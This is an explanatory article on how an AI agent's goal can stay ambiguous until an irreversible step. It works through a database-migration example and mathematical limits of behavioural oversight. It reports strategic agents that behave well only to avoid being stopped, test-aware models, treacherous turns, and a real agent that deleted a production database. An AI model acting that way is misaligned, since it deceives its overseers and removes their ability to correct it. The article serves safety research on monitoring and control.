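# Goal ambiguity that lasts until an irreversible action in long-running AI agents

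## What does it mean for a goal to stay ambiguous until an irreversible step?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and spending money. Its goal is ambiguous when everything it has done so far fits more than one account of what it is trying to achieve. This is often harmless because the difference shows up later in an action that a person can notice and correct. It becomes dangerous when the agent reaches a step that nobody can undo and more than one account still fits. Up to that step, an agent with the intended goal and an agent with a mistaken one may have done identical work, so a supervisor had no grounds for stopping one rather than the other.

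### Agents, trajectories and goal hypotheses

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes current agents as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and planning again, over workflows that last from minutes to hours. Usually, a user hands over a request and gets control back only when the agent has finished or failed. The full sequence of the agent's actions and observations in one task is its trajectory, and the part that has happened so far is a prefix. Anyone supervising a running agent has only the prefix to go on.

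A goal hypothesis is a possible account of what the agent is trying to achieve. The simplest case has two hypotheses, the intended goal and one wrong goal. "Goal" here means a way of predicting what the agent will do, including in situations it has not yet met, and implies nothing about feelings or wishes. Two goal hypotheses are observationally equivalent over a prefix of the trajectory if they give every possible observation in it the same probability. While that holds, the log gives no evidence for one over the other, however closely it is read. The first step at which they lead to different observable actions is the divergence step, *d*. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous language-model systems fail, notes that over a long trajectory even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

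Suppose a company pays too much for an old database and tells an agent to move its records to a cheaper store and retire the old one. The job takes 40 steps. The agent lists the tables, copies them one after another (reaching rarely read ones, such as closed accounts, at step 12), tests the copies, switches the company's applications to the new store, and permanently deletes the old one at step 38. The company wants every record to stay usable, at lower cost. The wrong goal is to get the lowest storage bill. For most of the 40 steps, an agent would run the same commands under either goal, because a lower bill is part of what the company wants.

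### Irreversibility comes in degrees

Whether deleting a database is irreversible depends on facts that aren't in the command, even though it seems like the clearest example of an irreversible step.

Zhai and colleagues sort agent actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state, as when a correction follows a mistaken email. Irreversible actions, such as deleting unique data without a backup, have no compensation or only one whose cost is prohibitive. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends partly on the cost of compensation and partly on the circumstances, since the same delete command is final only if no other copy exists. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a method for screening agents'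 tool calls, also credits earlier work in reinforcement learning (training by reward) with replacing a yes-or-no criterion of reversibility with a graded one.

Besides cost, it matters who can undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a five-level scale: no external effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. On their account, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, and the party responsible for the action must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action counts as "hard to recover" if its repair needs another person or an outside process, and so do changes to access rights and credentials. Assigning these levels takes judgement. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings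 matched the pair's own draft registry and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who could perform the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi rightly decline to treat that result as an accuracy score, but it suggests that people could disagree about where an agent's point of no return lies even when they have a list of its tools.

Reversing a step also tends to destroy more work as time passes, because others build on the new state. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, undoing an agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased every change a second writer had made in the meantime. Similarly, in the migration, once the company's applications start writing new orders to the new store, returning to the old one loses those orders, even though the old store is still intact.

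A provider may still be able to reverse a deletion that its customer cannot, as an incident in April 2026 shows. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database at its hosting provider, Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, explains that customers who deleted the same data from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the API the agent used deleted it immediately. The deletion also made the customer's backups appear unavailable, but Railway kept separate offsite copies for disaster recovery. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the founder of PocketOS described a 30-hour ordeal, of which the restoration took about 30 minutes once he and Railway's chief executive were in contact.

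The irreversible step, *h*, is therefore the first step that either does harm nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense, or removes the means of correction in a way that is just as hard to reverse. The second kind of step is easy to overlook because it may do no immediate harm. An agent that deletes backups or revokes the administrator's credentials leaves the original records intact, but it makes the next mistake permanent.

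Research on agents does not yet offer many ways to undo a mistaken action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. That count includes restoring an agent's own stored memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect on the outside world, and the last of these is rarer still. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no planner, however capable, can fully satisfy the user. The result follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means the limit lies in the tools and the task, where someone can change it, rather than in the agent's skill.

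### The same goal, showing at three different times

The wrong goal in the migration can become apparent before, at or after step 38, depending on how the company has set up the task.

| How the company set up the task | What an agent seeking the lowest bill does differently | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| No backups exist; the tests check only that the applications run | Skips copying the rarely read tables at step 12 | *d* = 12, before *h* = 38 |
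| Backups exist and should stay; step 38 will not run until every table has a matching copy | Deletes the backups together with the old store at step 38 | *d* = *h* = 38 |
| The plan retires the backups with the old store; step 38 again requires matching copies | Prunes the new store from step 39 | *d* = 39, after *h* = 38 |

When the agent skips the tables at step 12, the company can detect the mistake because the log lacks a copy command that the intended goal would have produced. Until the agent deletes the old store at step 38, running that command fixes the mistake, so anyone who stops the agent between step 12 and step 37 saves the records. Those steps form the intervention window, which runs from the first visible sign of a wrong goal to the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. "Visible" means only that the log contains the sign. A manager who reads a progress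 summary, or who assumes that someone retired those tables years ago, will miss it, and the agent will delete the only copy of the records.

Because the old store can't be deleted until its tables match the copies, the agent seeking the lowest bill copies everything, including closed accounts. It has no use for those accounts, but the large saving comes from deleting the old store. The prefix up to step 37 is therefore the same under both goals. If the agent then deletes the old store and the backups in a single command, that command is the first sign of the wrong goal, and it also removes the means of correction. If the new store later turns out to hold corrupted records, the company has nothing to compare them with. The intervention window is therefore empty. Pre-execution review, in which someone inspects a proposed action before it takes effect, could still work because the proposed command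 differs from the one the company would want.

Late pruning defeats even that. At step 38 both goals produce the same command, which the company asked for and a careful reviewer would approve. The deletion is the right action under the intended goal, but it counts as the irreversible step because it removes the last other copy of the records. If the old store had survived one step longer, another copy command could have repaired the pruning at step 39. Someone who halts the agent at the first pruned table does save the remaining ones, but an alarm triggered by behaviour that looks wrong will come too late to save the first.

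### How a wrong goal fits everything so far

One source of the wrong goal is the instruction. "Move our records to the cheaper store and retire the old one" leaves out that every record has to survive, because the writer thought this was too obvious to mention. The agent has to supply the missing requirement, and the text also allows it to put saving money first. Abdelwahab describes the Railway deletion in a similar way. An agent works from an interpretation of its task, the interpretation can drift, and this agent settled on deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The incident is an imperfect example, though. In the explanation that Leib reports, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. That would be a false belief about the system rather than a wrong goal, and an explanation that a model produces afterwards is weak evidence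 for either. The deletion was also a sudden response to a credentials problem, with no long period of ambiguous good conduct before it.

Training can also produce a wrong goal even when the designers specified the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) is the standard experimental demonstration of this failure. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent still acts competently in situations unlike those in its training, but appears to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. It requires both training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy, which is a simpler target that correlates with the intended one throughout training but diverges from it later. Neither guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy.

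Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right during training. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

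Scores alone can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. A visible divergence doesn't settle what the agent is after either. Langosco and colleagues' first results fit "move right" and "move towards the wall" equally well, and they had to run further experiments to favour "move right".

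CoinRun has no irreversible step, and an agent that misses the coin only loses ten points. Its agents were also small networks that learned from pixels, unlike a language model that can state the company's intentions in good English. The experiment therefore proves that a wrong goal can persist through a great deal of flawless behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in current systems. In a later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) analysed 108 maze agents, most of which had trained on one target object and then on another. The agents behaved predictably when placed among unfamiliar pairs of objects. A simple score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted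 through the second, so good performance on the latest objective does not show that an earlier one has gone.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved results, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already gone wrong. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent had no doubt about the coin to report. By analogy, a migration agent that tracks only the bill would not ask about closed accounts.

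Better feedback during training reduces goal ambiguity but does not eliminate it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer questions, including some about facts that their developers cannot observe. One system might report what it believes, while another might give whatever answer the human evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems get perfect scores. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. This does not make the dishonest system likely, but it does mean that a perfect training record cannot prove that a system has the intended goal.

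### Misunderstanding and strategy

An agent's goal can stay ambiguous without the agent hiding anything. In the innocent case, the agent has misread the task or learned a proxy, and it acts on that goal whenever the task gives it the chance. In the strategic case, it has a conflicting goal and behaves well because it knows people would stop it if they found out. The extreme form of the strategic case is the treacherous turn, which LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* entry describes as a hypothetical event in which an advanced system stops pretending to be aligned once it is powerful enough to do so without risk.

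Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, illustrates the difference with two gardens whose owners both want native plants in a natural style. The system tending one has come to equate beauty with symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and cheerfully explains why. The other system understands its owner's taste but seeks the least work, so it sets out native flowers for inspections and lets the plot revert to grass afterwards. Both owners end up with a garden they dislike, and Young argues that they could not tell from occasional visits which failure they have.

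His formal version uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *A* is the agent's actual goal, *B* is its behaviour, and *O* is 1 if anyone is observing and 0 if not. If a system has the wrong goal but isn't deceptive, its behaviour reveals the goal about equally well whether or not it is observed (I(A;B | O=1) ≈ I(A;B | O=0)). If it is deceptive, its behaviour reveals far less under observation (I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0)). Comparing observed and unobserved behaviour could therefore distinguish the two.

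In the migration, that comparison may show no difference, because the log records all 40 steps and the agent is observed throughout. An innocent agent copies the closed accounts because the procedure requires it, then prunes them at step 39 as another way to save resources. A strategic agent copies them because leaving them out would get it stopped, then prunes them at step 39 because the old store is gone by then. Both agents issue the same commands, but they need different remedies. Adding "every record must remain readable afterwards" to the instruction would probably correct the innocent agent, and it might well answer candidly if asked directly at step 30 about its plans for the closed accounts. The strategic agent would learn nothing from the added sentence because it already knows what the company wants, and it has a reason to give a reassuring answer to the question.

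## Why can watching longer not separate two goals that produce the same actions?

When two goals are observationally equivalent, each observation gives a supervisor no information about which one an agent has, so a long record is no better than a short one. A supervisor who is unsure of the goal will usually want to see more of the agent's work before deciding anything, and this helps with most kinds of uncertainty because each observation adds a little information. A few lines of probability theory prove that it does not help here, and also show how much observation is needed when the two goals differ slightly.

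### What a clean record does to the odds

Write *G* for the intended goal and *W* for the wrong one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, takes a simple form for two hypotheses:

P(*W* | record) / P(*G* | record) = [P(*W*) / P(*G*)] × [P(record | *W*) / P(record | *G*)]

The left side is the reader's odds on the wrong goal after reading the record. The right side is the prior odds (the reader's odds before reading it) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record is under each goal.

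The likelihood ratio can be calculated one step at a time. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on everything so far, and the environment responds. The response depends on the action and not on the motive behind it. For example, a database returns the same rows to anyone who sends the same query. The probabilities of the responses therefore cancel, so the ratio for each step is the chance that an agent with goal *W* would take this action at this point, divided by the chance that an agent with goal *G* would. Observational equivalence makes each ratio 1, so their product is also 1, however long the prefix is. A supervisor who began with a 5% suspicion of the wrong goal still has a 5% suspicion at the end.

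An expert, or a second AI system that reads every line, cannot tell the two goals apart any better than a less skilled reader. Either can only compute some score or summary from the record, and each possible result is as likely under one goal as under the other.

A clean record still lowers the risk of a wrong goal. Suppose the supervisor assigns an 80% probability to the intended goal, 15% to a wrong goal that would certainly have shown by now, and 5% to a wrong goal that would not have. Good conduct rules out the first wrong goal, so the probability of the intended goal rises to about 94% and the total risk of a wrong goal falls from 20% to about 6%. This is why people are often right to trust an agent with a good record. But the second wrong goal also becomes more probable, rising from 5% to 5.9%, because a clean record was just as likely under it as under the intended goal. Further good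 conduct changes neither probability. The remaining 5.9% depends entirely on the supervisor's starting probabilities, which have to come from outside this log.

### The errors that no test can avoid

People may disagree about priors, so this version of the argument does not use them. Any rule that uses the record to decide between "stop" and "continue", whether it is a checklist, a trained classifier or a coin flip, can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, stopping an agent that has the intended goal, with probability α, or it can miss, letting an agent with the wrong goal continue, with probability β.

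The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. "The rule returns stop" is one such event. It has probability 1 − β under the wrong goal and α under the intended one, so

(1 − β) − α ≤ TV, and therefore α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

While two goals produce the same actions, the supervisor's observations have the same distribution under both, however long the supervisor watches. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 0, and by the two-point bound, the false alarm rate and the miss rate of any stopping rule sum to at least 1. A rule that never stops an agent has no false alarms but misses every wrong goal, while a rule that stops 90% of the agents with the wrong goal also stops 90% of those with the right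 one. The supervisor may have good reasons to trade one error for the other, but no rule does better than stopping agents at random with a suitably chosen probability.

### Goals that are almost equivalent

Requiring two goals to produce exactly the same actions is a strong condition. An agent that mainly aims to reduce storage costs might check a table's size slightly more or less often than one that doesn't, and that small difference would be evidence of its goal. How well watching can separate the goals depends on how much of this evidence accumulates before the irreversible step.

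The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio P(record | *G*) / P(record | *W*) over the records that an agent with goal *G* would produce. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total for a whole record is the sum of the contributions from its steps, each averaged over the histories that the agent reaches. If no step contributes more than ε, *n* steps contribute at most *n*ε. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2).

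For a difference of 0.0001 nats per step over 200 steps, the calculation runs:

- KL ≤ 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02
- TV ≤ √(0.02/2) = 0.1
- α + β ≥ 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Suppose that at every step an agent either runs an optional size check or skips it. An agent with the intended goal runs the check 50% of the time, and an agent with the wrong goal runs it about 49.3% of the time. Over 200 steps, the expected counts are 100 and 98.6 checks, while chance alone typically moves the count by about seven in either direction. A test that wrongly stops 5% of the agents with the intended goal would miss at least 85% of the agents with the wrong one.

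Repeated runs do help here because the divergence adds up across independent runs as it does across steps. The table uses the size-check example and a normal approximation for the best possible test.

| Steps observed | Total KL (nats) | Lowest α + β that Pinsker's inequality permits | α + β for the best test | α + β under exact equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (1 run) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |
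| 2,000 (10 runs) | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 20,000 (100 runs) | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 54,000 (270 runs) | 5.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

If the two goals lead to size checks at different rates, the expected gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap eventually stands out. If the rates are the same, the expected gap stays at zero however many runs there are. More data then gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent runs size checks, but that rate is the same under both goals.

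Even in the favourable case, the supervisor needs 270 independent runs of an agent with the same goal every time, and has to know to count size checks. Someone who searches through thousands of possible signs will find a few that look suspicious by chance. A company migrating one database has only one run, and would have to do the other 269 on copies of it.

The same divergence can also take the form of a rare giveaway. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of doing something that an agent with the intended goal never does. That is again about 0.0001 nats per step. The giveaway appears in only 2% of 200-step runs, but over 30,000 steps there is a 95% chance of seeing it, and one sighting shows that the goal is wrong. This is much less useful if the giveaway is itself the irreversible step, because the supervisor then learns about the wrong goal only after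 the damage is done.

### Finite tests and growing ones

The same reasoning applies to a whole programme of tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an evaluator who observes a model's behaviour and wants to infer whether the model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms everywhere and not only where someone has looked. His theorem has three assumptions:

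- The evaluator observes behaviour only over a finite set of interaction histories.
- The possible policies (rules that give the probability of each action) include ones that respond to signals correlated with being evaluated.
- At least two hypotheses about the model's alignment lead to the same policy on the observed histories and to different policies elsewhere.

So no behavioural test confined to those histories can identify which hypothesis is true. In the proof, the probability of each observed history is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over whatever signals the model receives. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so every possible set of test results has the same probability under both.

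The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the proof makes no real use of the second. Two policies that match on every tested history will pass or fail together even if the model does not detect the test. Responding to signs of a test matters because it makes the third assumption easier to satisfy, since a model that can recognise a test has a simple way to match another policy during tests and diverge from it elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and conditional, and explicitly does not claim that compliant behaviour implies deception. He also built a small language model whose perfect compliance under an explicit test signal did not carry over to situations without the signal. This proves that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

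His grid-world simulation shows that even 100,000 test episodes can fail to tell two agents apart. An agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, and in every test layout visible guardrails surround the bridge. One simulated agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first failed in 0.009% of cases and the second in 0.008%. In layouts where the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of cases and the second in 48.381%. At that rate, five episodes with the new layouts would have had about a 96% chance of exposing the second agent.

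Continually widening the tests does not guarantee that an evaluator will catch an unsafe system. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) examines verifiers that inspect behaviour on a finite window of inputs, which can change or grow at each stage. He calls a verifier faithful if it passes every system that behaves correctly inside the window. He proves that for any faithful verifier there is a sequence of systems, each a modification of the one before, in which every system violates the safety property but passes at its stage. The construction is a lookup table. If the tests at stage *t* cover inputs 0 to *t*, the system at that stage answers those correctly and gets everything from *t* + 1 onwards wrong, so the pass rate is always 100%.

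That construction only works because the builder knows the window in advance. If an evaluator picks inputs at random after the system is fixed, and the system goes wrong on 1% of the inputs in the pool, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident. His result therefore limits what a passed test can guarantee, especially against an adversary who knows the test, but it doesn't estimate how often tests are misleading. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports a related theorem by Agarwal that finite observations cannot generally certify alignment over an open-ended range of inputs. Großmann likewise cautions that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

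Both theorems assume infinitely many inputs, or at least more than anyone can test. Goals can diverge late even without that assumption. In a finite task of 40 steps, two goals can produce the same actions until the last few steps.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning faced a version of this problem long before language-model agents existed. It tries to work out an agent's reward function, a numerical score for each situation and action, by watching how the agent behaves. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell observed that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case of an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does, which makes any observed behaviour optimal.

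Several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They work out what remains undetermined for several kinds of evidence, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, the data has the same distribution under both, so no method of estimation can tell them apart.

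Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward describes the same goal in different units. Potential shaping gives an agent a bonus for entering a state and takes away a matching amount when it leaves. These gains and losses cancel along any route, apart from a term fixed by the starting point, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. Ambiguity about situations the agent hasn't reached is more troubling. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, besides potential shaping, the reward can take any value in situations that the observed agent reaches with probability zero. A supervisor watching an agent halfway through a task is in a similar position, because the record doesn't include the situations that lie ahead. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent that plans may prepare at step 20 for something it wants at step 39, and the preparation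 would be evidence. But a wrong goal that needs no preparation would leave no such evidence.

The older result is therefore stronger than the one about delayed divergence, because it holds even for an observer who knows the agent's complete policy and not just the early part of its behaviour. But it is also less worrying, because two rewards that produce the same policy in an environment will never cause different behaviour there. If two agents' goals diverge late, the agents do eventually act differently in the same environment, and by then it may be too late.

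Work on inverse reinforcement learning also shows that changing the agent's environment can separate goals that longer observation cannot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward. They then consider agents with entropy regularisation, whose choices are partly random, so that the frequency of an action reflects how strongly the agent prefers it. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant after seeing it act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future. Changing the environment helps because bonuses that cancel out under one set of rules generally affect behaviour under another. The method assumes that the agent has the same reward in both environments and that its choices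 are random in the way described, and neither assumption is safe for a language model.

An agent's actions also depend on its beliefs. An agent that deletes a table may want to free up storage, or it may wrongly think the table is a duplicate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that nobody can infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that both are usually in doubt for language models, but suggests that coding agents may be easier to interpret than purely conversational models because they take real actions that can contradict what they say.

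### What behaviour does establish

These negative results assume little about how an agent chooses. Behaviour is much more informative under stronger assumptions. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. An observer who knows the goals can extract the agent's predictive model of its environment from its policy, and the extracted model is more accurate when the agent can handle longer chains of sub-goals.

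Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They assume that the agent has a world model that gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in the environment where it was observed, and that the agent chooses whatever it expects to yield the highest utility. The observer sees the decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the world model. An agent is "weakly predictable" in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be wrong under every world model compatible with the evidence.

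Sometimes none of an agent's possible choices can be ruled out. In Bellot and colleagues' running example, a medical system has learned exactly how often each of two treatments succeeds, and doctors want to use it on patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Two world models fit all the existing data perfectly. Under one, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. The system's choice would therefore depend on which model it had learned, which the existing data cannot show.

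In other cases the record is enough. Suppose, with different numbers, that 90% of past patients already had the improved blood pressure. Of everyone who received treatment A, 85% were in that group and were treated successfully, while of everyone who received treatment B, 40% were in that group and were treated unsuccessfully. The observer doesn't know what the system believes about the remaining 10% of patients, so the cautious assumption is that A would fail for all of them and B would work for all of them. A still succeeds in 85% of cases and B in at most 60%, so a system that maximises success will not choose B, whatever its world model. Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation and gives an exact condition. If the inequality fails, there are two world models that fit the data and recommend different decisions.

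Bellot and colleagues express their bounds as the smallest possible advantage of one decision over another, on a scale where −1 means no information and anything above 0 rules out the second decision. For the original medical example, the two bounds are −0.4 and −0.8. If the system's model may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, they loosen to −0.55 and −0.88, so the method tolerates some error. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. But if the agent knows that something about its environment has changed and doesn't know how, no earlier data can rule out any decision.

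All of this assumes that the observer can see the utility the agent is maximising, but that utility is in doubt when the goal is ambiguous. Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent has adopted a proxy that nothing links to the intended measure, its past behaviour places no limit on what it will do in a new environment. They then assume that whenever the intended measure indicates health, the agent's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The bounds become −0.64 and −0.82, which are informative but don't exclude either treatment. Their formula for this case multiplies two numbers no greater than 1 and subtracts 1, so the result is never above zero. Ruling out a decision would take a further assumption, for example about how the agent's measure behaves when the intended one indicates illness. The agent's own utility never appears in the record, so support for such assumptions has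 to come from elsewhere.

### Evidence that can still separate the goals

Two goals that produce the same actions over one set of histories may produce different actions over another, and a supervisor can sometimes choose a set where they differ. Suppose that in one situation an agent with the intended goal would take a certain action 99% of the time, and an agent with the wrong goal only 1% of the time. If the supervisor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has the wrong goal, a single observation there raises that probability to about 84% if the agent does the wrong thing and lowers it to about 0.05% if it does the right one. Two hundred steps of nearly equivalent behaviour would change that probability far less. The supervisor has to be able to create the situation without causing the harm itself, and the agent has to behave as it would in real use, which an agent that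 responds to signs of a test may not do.

If the same model has already completed similar jobs, and someone recorded what it did after the step where the goals diverge, an observer can also use those records to distinguish the two goals, even though the current log cannot separate them. The records give the observer a better-founded prior.

Equivalence also depends on what the record contains. Two agents with identical progress summaries may have different command logs, and even identical commands may come from different internal computations. Santos-Grueiro proposes adding a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to the evidence. If two hypotheses lead to different patterns of activation on some histories, they are no longer equivalent, even when every action matches. He does not claim that current tools can provide guarantees. An evaluator would also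 have to know which pattern goes with which goal, and the obvious way to learn that is from models whose goals are already known.

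## How does the position of the irreversible step limit the time left to intervene?

When two goals lead to different actions, a supervisor benefits from the difference only if they can notice it and stop the agent before the irreversible step. The time available depends on the gap between the step where the actions first differ and the irreversible step, and hardly at all on the length of the task.

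### The timing condition

The agent first acts differently at the divergence step *d*. One odd action may not be convincing, so suppose the detector, which could be a person or a program, needs *m* further steps of evidence after *d* before it raises an alarm. The stop then takes time to reach the agent, which completes another *r* steps in the meantime. The last step to run is *d* + *m* + *r*, so the stop prevents the irreversible step *h* only if

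*d* + *m* + *r* < *h*.

Suppose the agent deletes the old store at step *h* = 400 of the migration. An agent seeking the lowest bill first reveals that goal at step *d* = 390, and the alarm sounds *m* = 6 steps later, at step 396. If halting the agent takes *r* = 2 more steps, it stops after step 398 and the old store survives. If *r* = 5, the agent stops after step 401, when it has already deleted the store.

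The condition can be rearranged as *m* + *r* ≤ *h* − *d* − 1, where the right side is 9 in this example. The supervisor therefore has nine steps in total to notice the divergence and stop the agent. The 389 steps before the divergence don't affect this limit, so a 4,000-step task with the same ten-step gap between the divergence and the irreversible step also leaves nine.

The size of *m* depends on how much evidence each step provides and how sure the supervisor wants to be before stopping an agent. Suppose the supervisor starts with a 5% suspicion that the agent has the wrong goal and wants to reach 95%. The odds have to rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361, which takes about 5.9 nats of evidence. If each step from *d* onwards provides 0.85 nats on average, that takes about seven steps (*d* and six more, so *m* = 6). Lowering the threshold to 50% reduces this to four steps, so *m* falls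 to 3 and the supervisor can stop the agent in time even if *r* = 5. But then as many as half of the agents stopped could have the intended goal.

The formula counts *r* in steps, but the time a person has to respond also depends on how long each step takes. If someone takes two minutes to read an alarm and press stop, an agent that completes a step every five seconds will run 24 more steps, while one that takes a minute per step will run only two. A faster agent therefore leaves less time to intervene even if *d* and *h* are unchanged. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which proposes detecting harmful behaviour from a model's internal states, points out that a verdict delivered after the trajectory ends is too late to stop the email from being sent.

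A supervisor could try to gain time by raising the alarm before *d*, but an alarm based on actions that both goals produce would stop both agents. *Agent Safety From Within* describes an early alarm triggered by the wrong thing. A patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the detector's score crosses its threshold at the request, before the agent has done anything. The same kind of signal appears in cases where the agent goes on to refuse. Bringing *d* itself forward means changing the task. Worst-case distinctiveness measures how much room there is to do so. It is the largest number of steps an agent can take in a given environment before its actions reveal which goal it has.

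### Holding an action before it runs

Pre-execution review removes *r* because the agent waits for the reviewer. If the evidence becomes sufficient when the agent proposes step *d* + *m*, that step has not yet run, and the condition becomes

*d* + *m* ≤ *h*.

In the 400-step migration this is 396 ≤ 400, so review succeeds however long the reviewer takes. Holding only step 400 protects against the deletion as well as holding every step would, because by then the reviewer can read everything the agent has done since step 390. This saves much work, but someone must know in advance which step is irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's conflicting tool ratings suggest that people will not always agree on that.

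The effect on the three versions of the 40-step migration is as follows.

| What the agent seeking the lowest bill does | Watching completed steps | Holding step 38 for review |
|---|---|---|
| Skips tables (*d* = 12, *h* = 38) | Works if *m* + *r* ≤ 25 | Works if *m* ≤ 26 |
| Deletes the backups with the old store (*d* = *h* = 38) | Cannot work | Works if *m* = 0 |
| Prunes the new store afterwards (*d* = 39, *h* = 38) | Cannot work | Cannot work |

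When *d* = *h*, a reviewer has to recognize the problem from the proposed command alone, because no later evidence will arrive in time. Here a reviewer could, since the command names backups that the company wanted to keep. But a reviewer who sees only a button marked "Retire old storage?" would approve the command.

When the goals diverge after *h*, a reviewer who refuses the command at step 38 must also refuse it from the agent with the intended goal.

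Several systems already hold actions in this way. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, defines the first hazard step as the earliest whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if it ran, and aims to hold or block that action. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests a gate on agents that damage correct work after being falsely accused of an error. The gate withholds destructive calls until the agent cites new, checkable evidence in the workspace or a user confirms a second time. Across two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, it reduced this over-correction by about 72%. The agents still accepted more false accusations than they did under a written rule demanding evidence, so part of the gate's benefit came from preventing damage after an agent had accepted a false accusation.

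That gate works because the accusation is false and the workspace contains no evidence for it. In the late-pruning case, the agent could truthfully cite a matching copy of every table, and the company would confirm the deletion.

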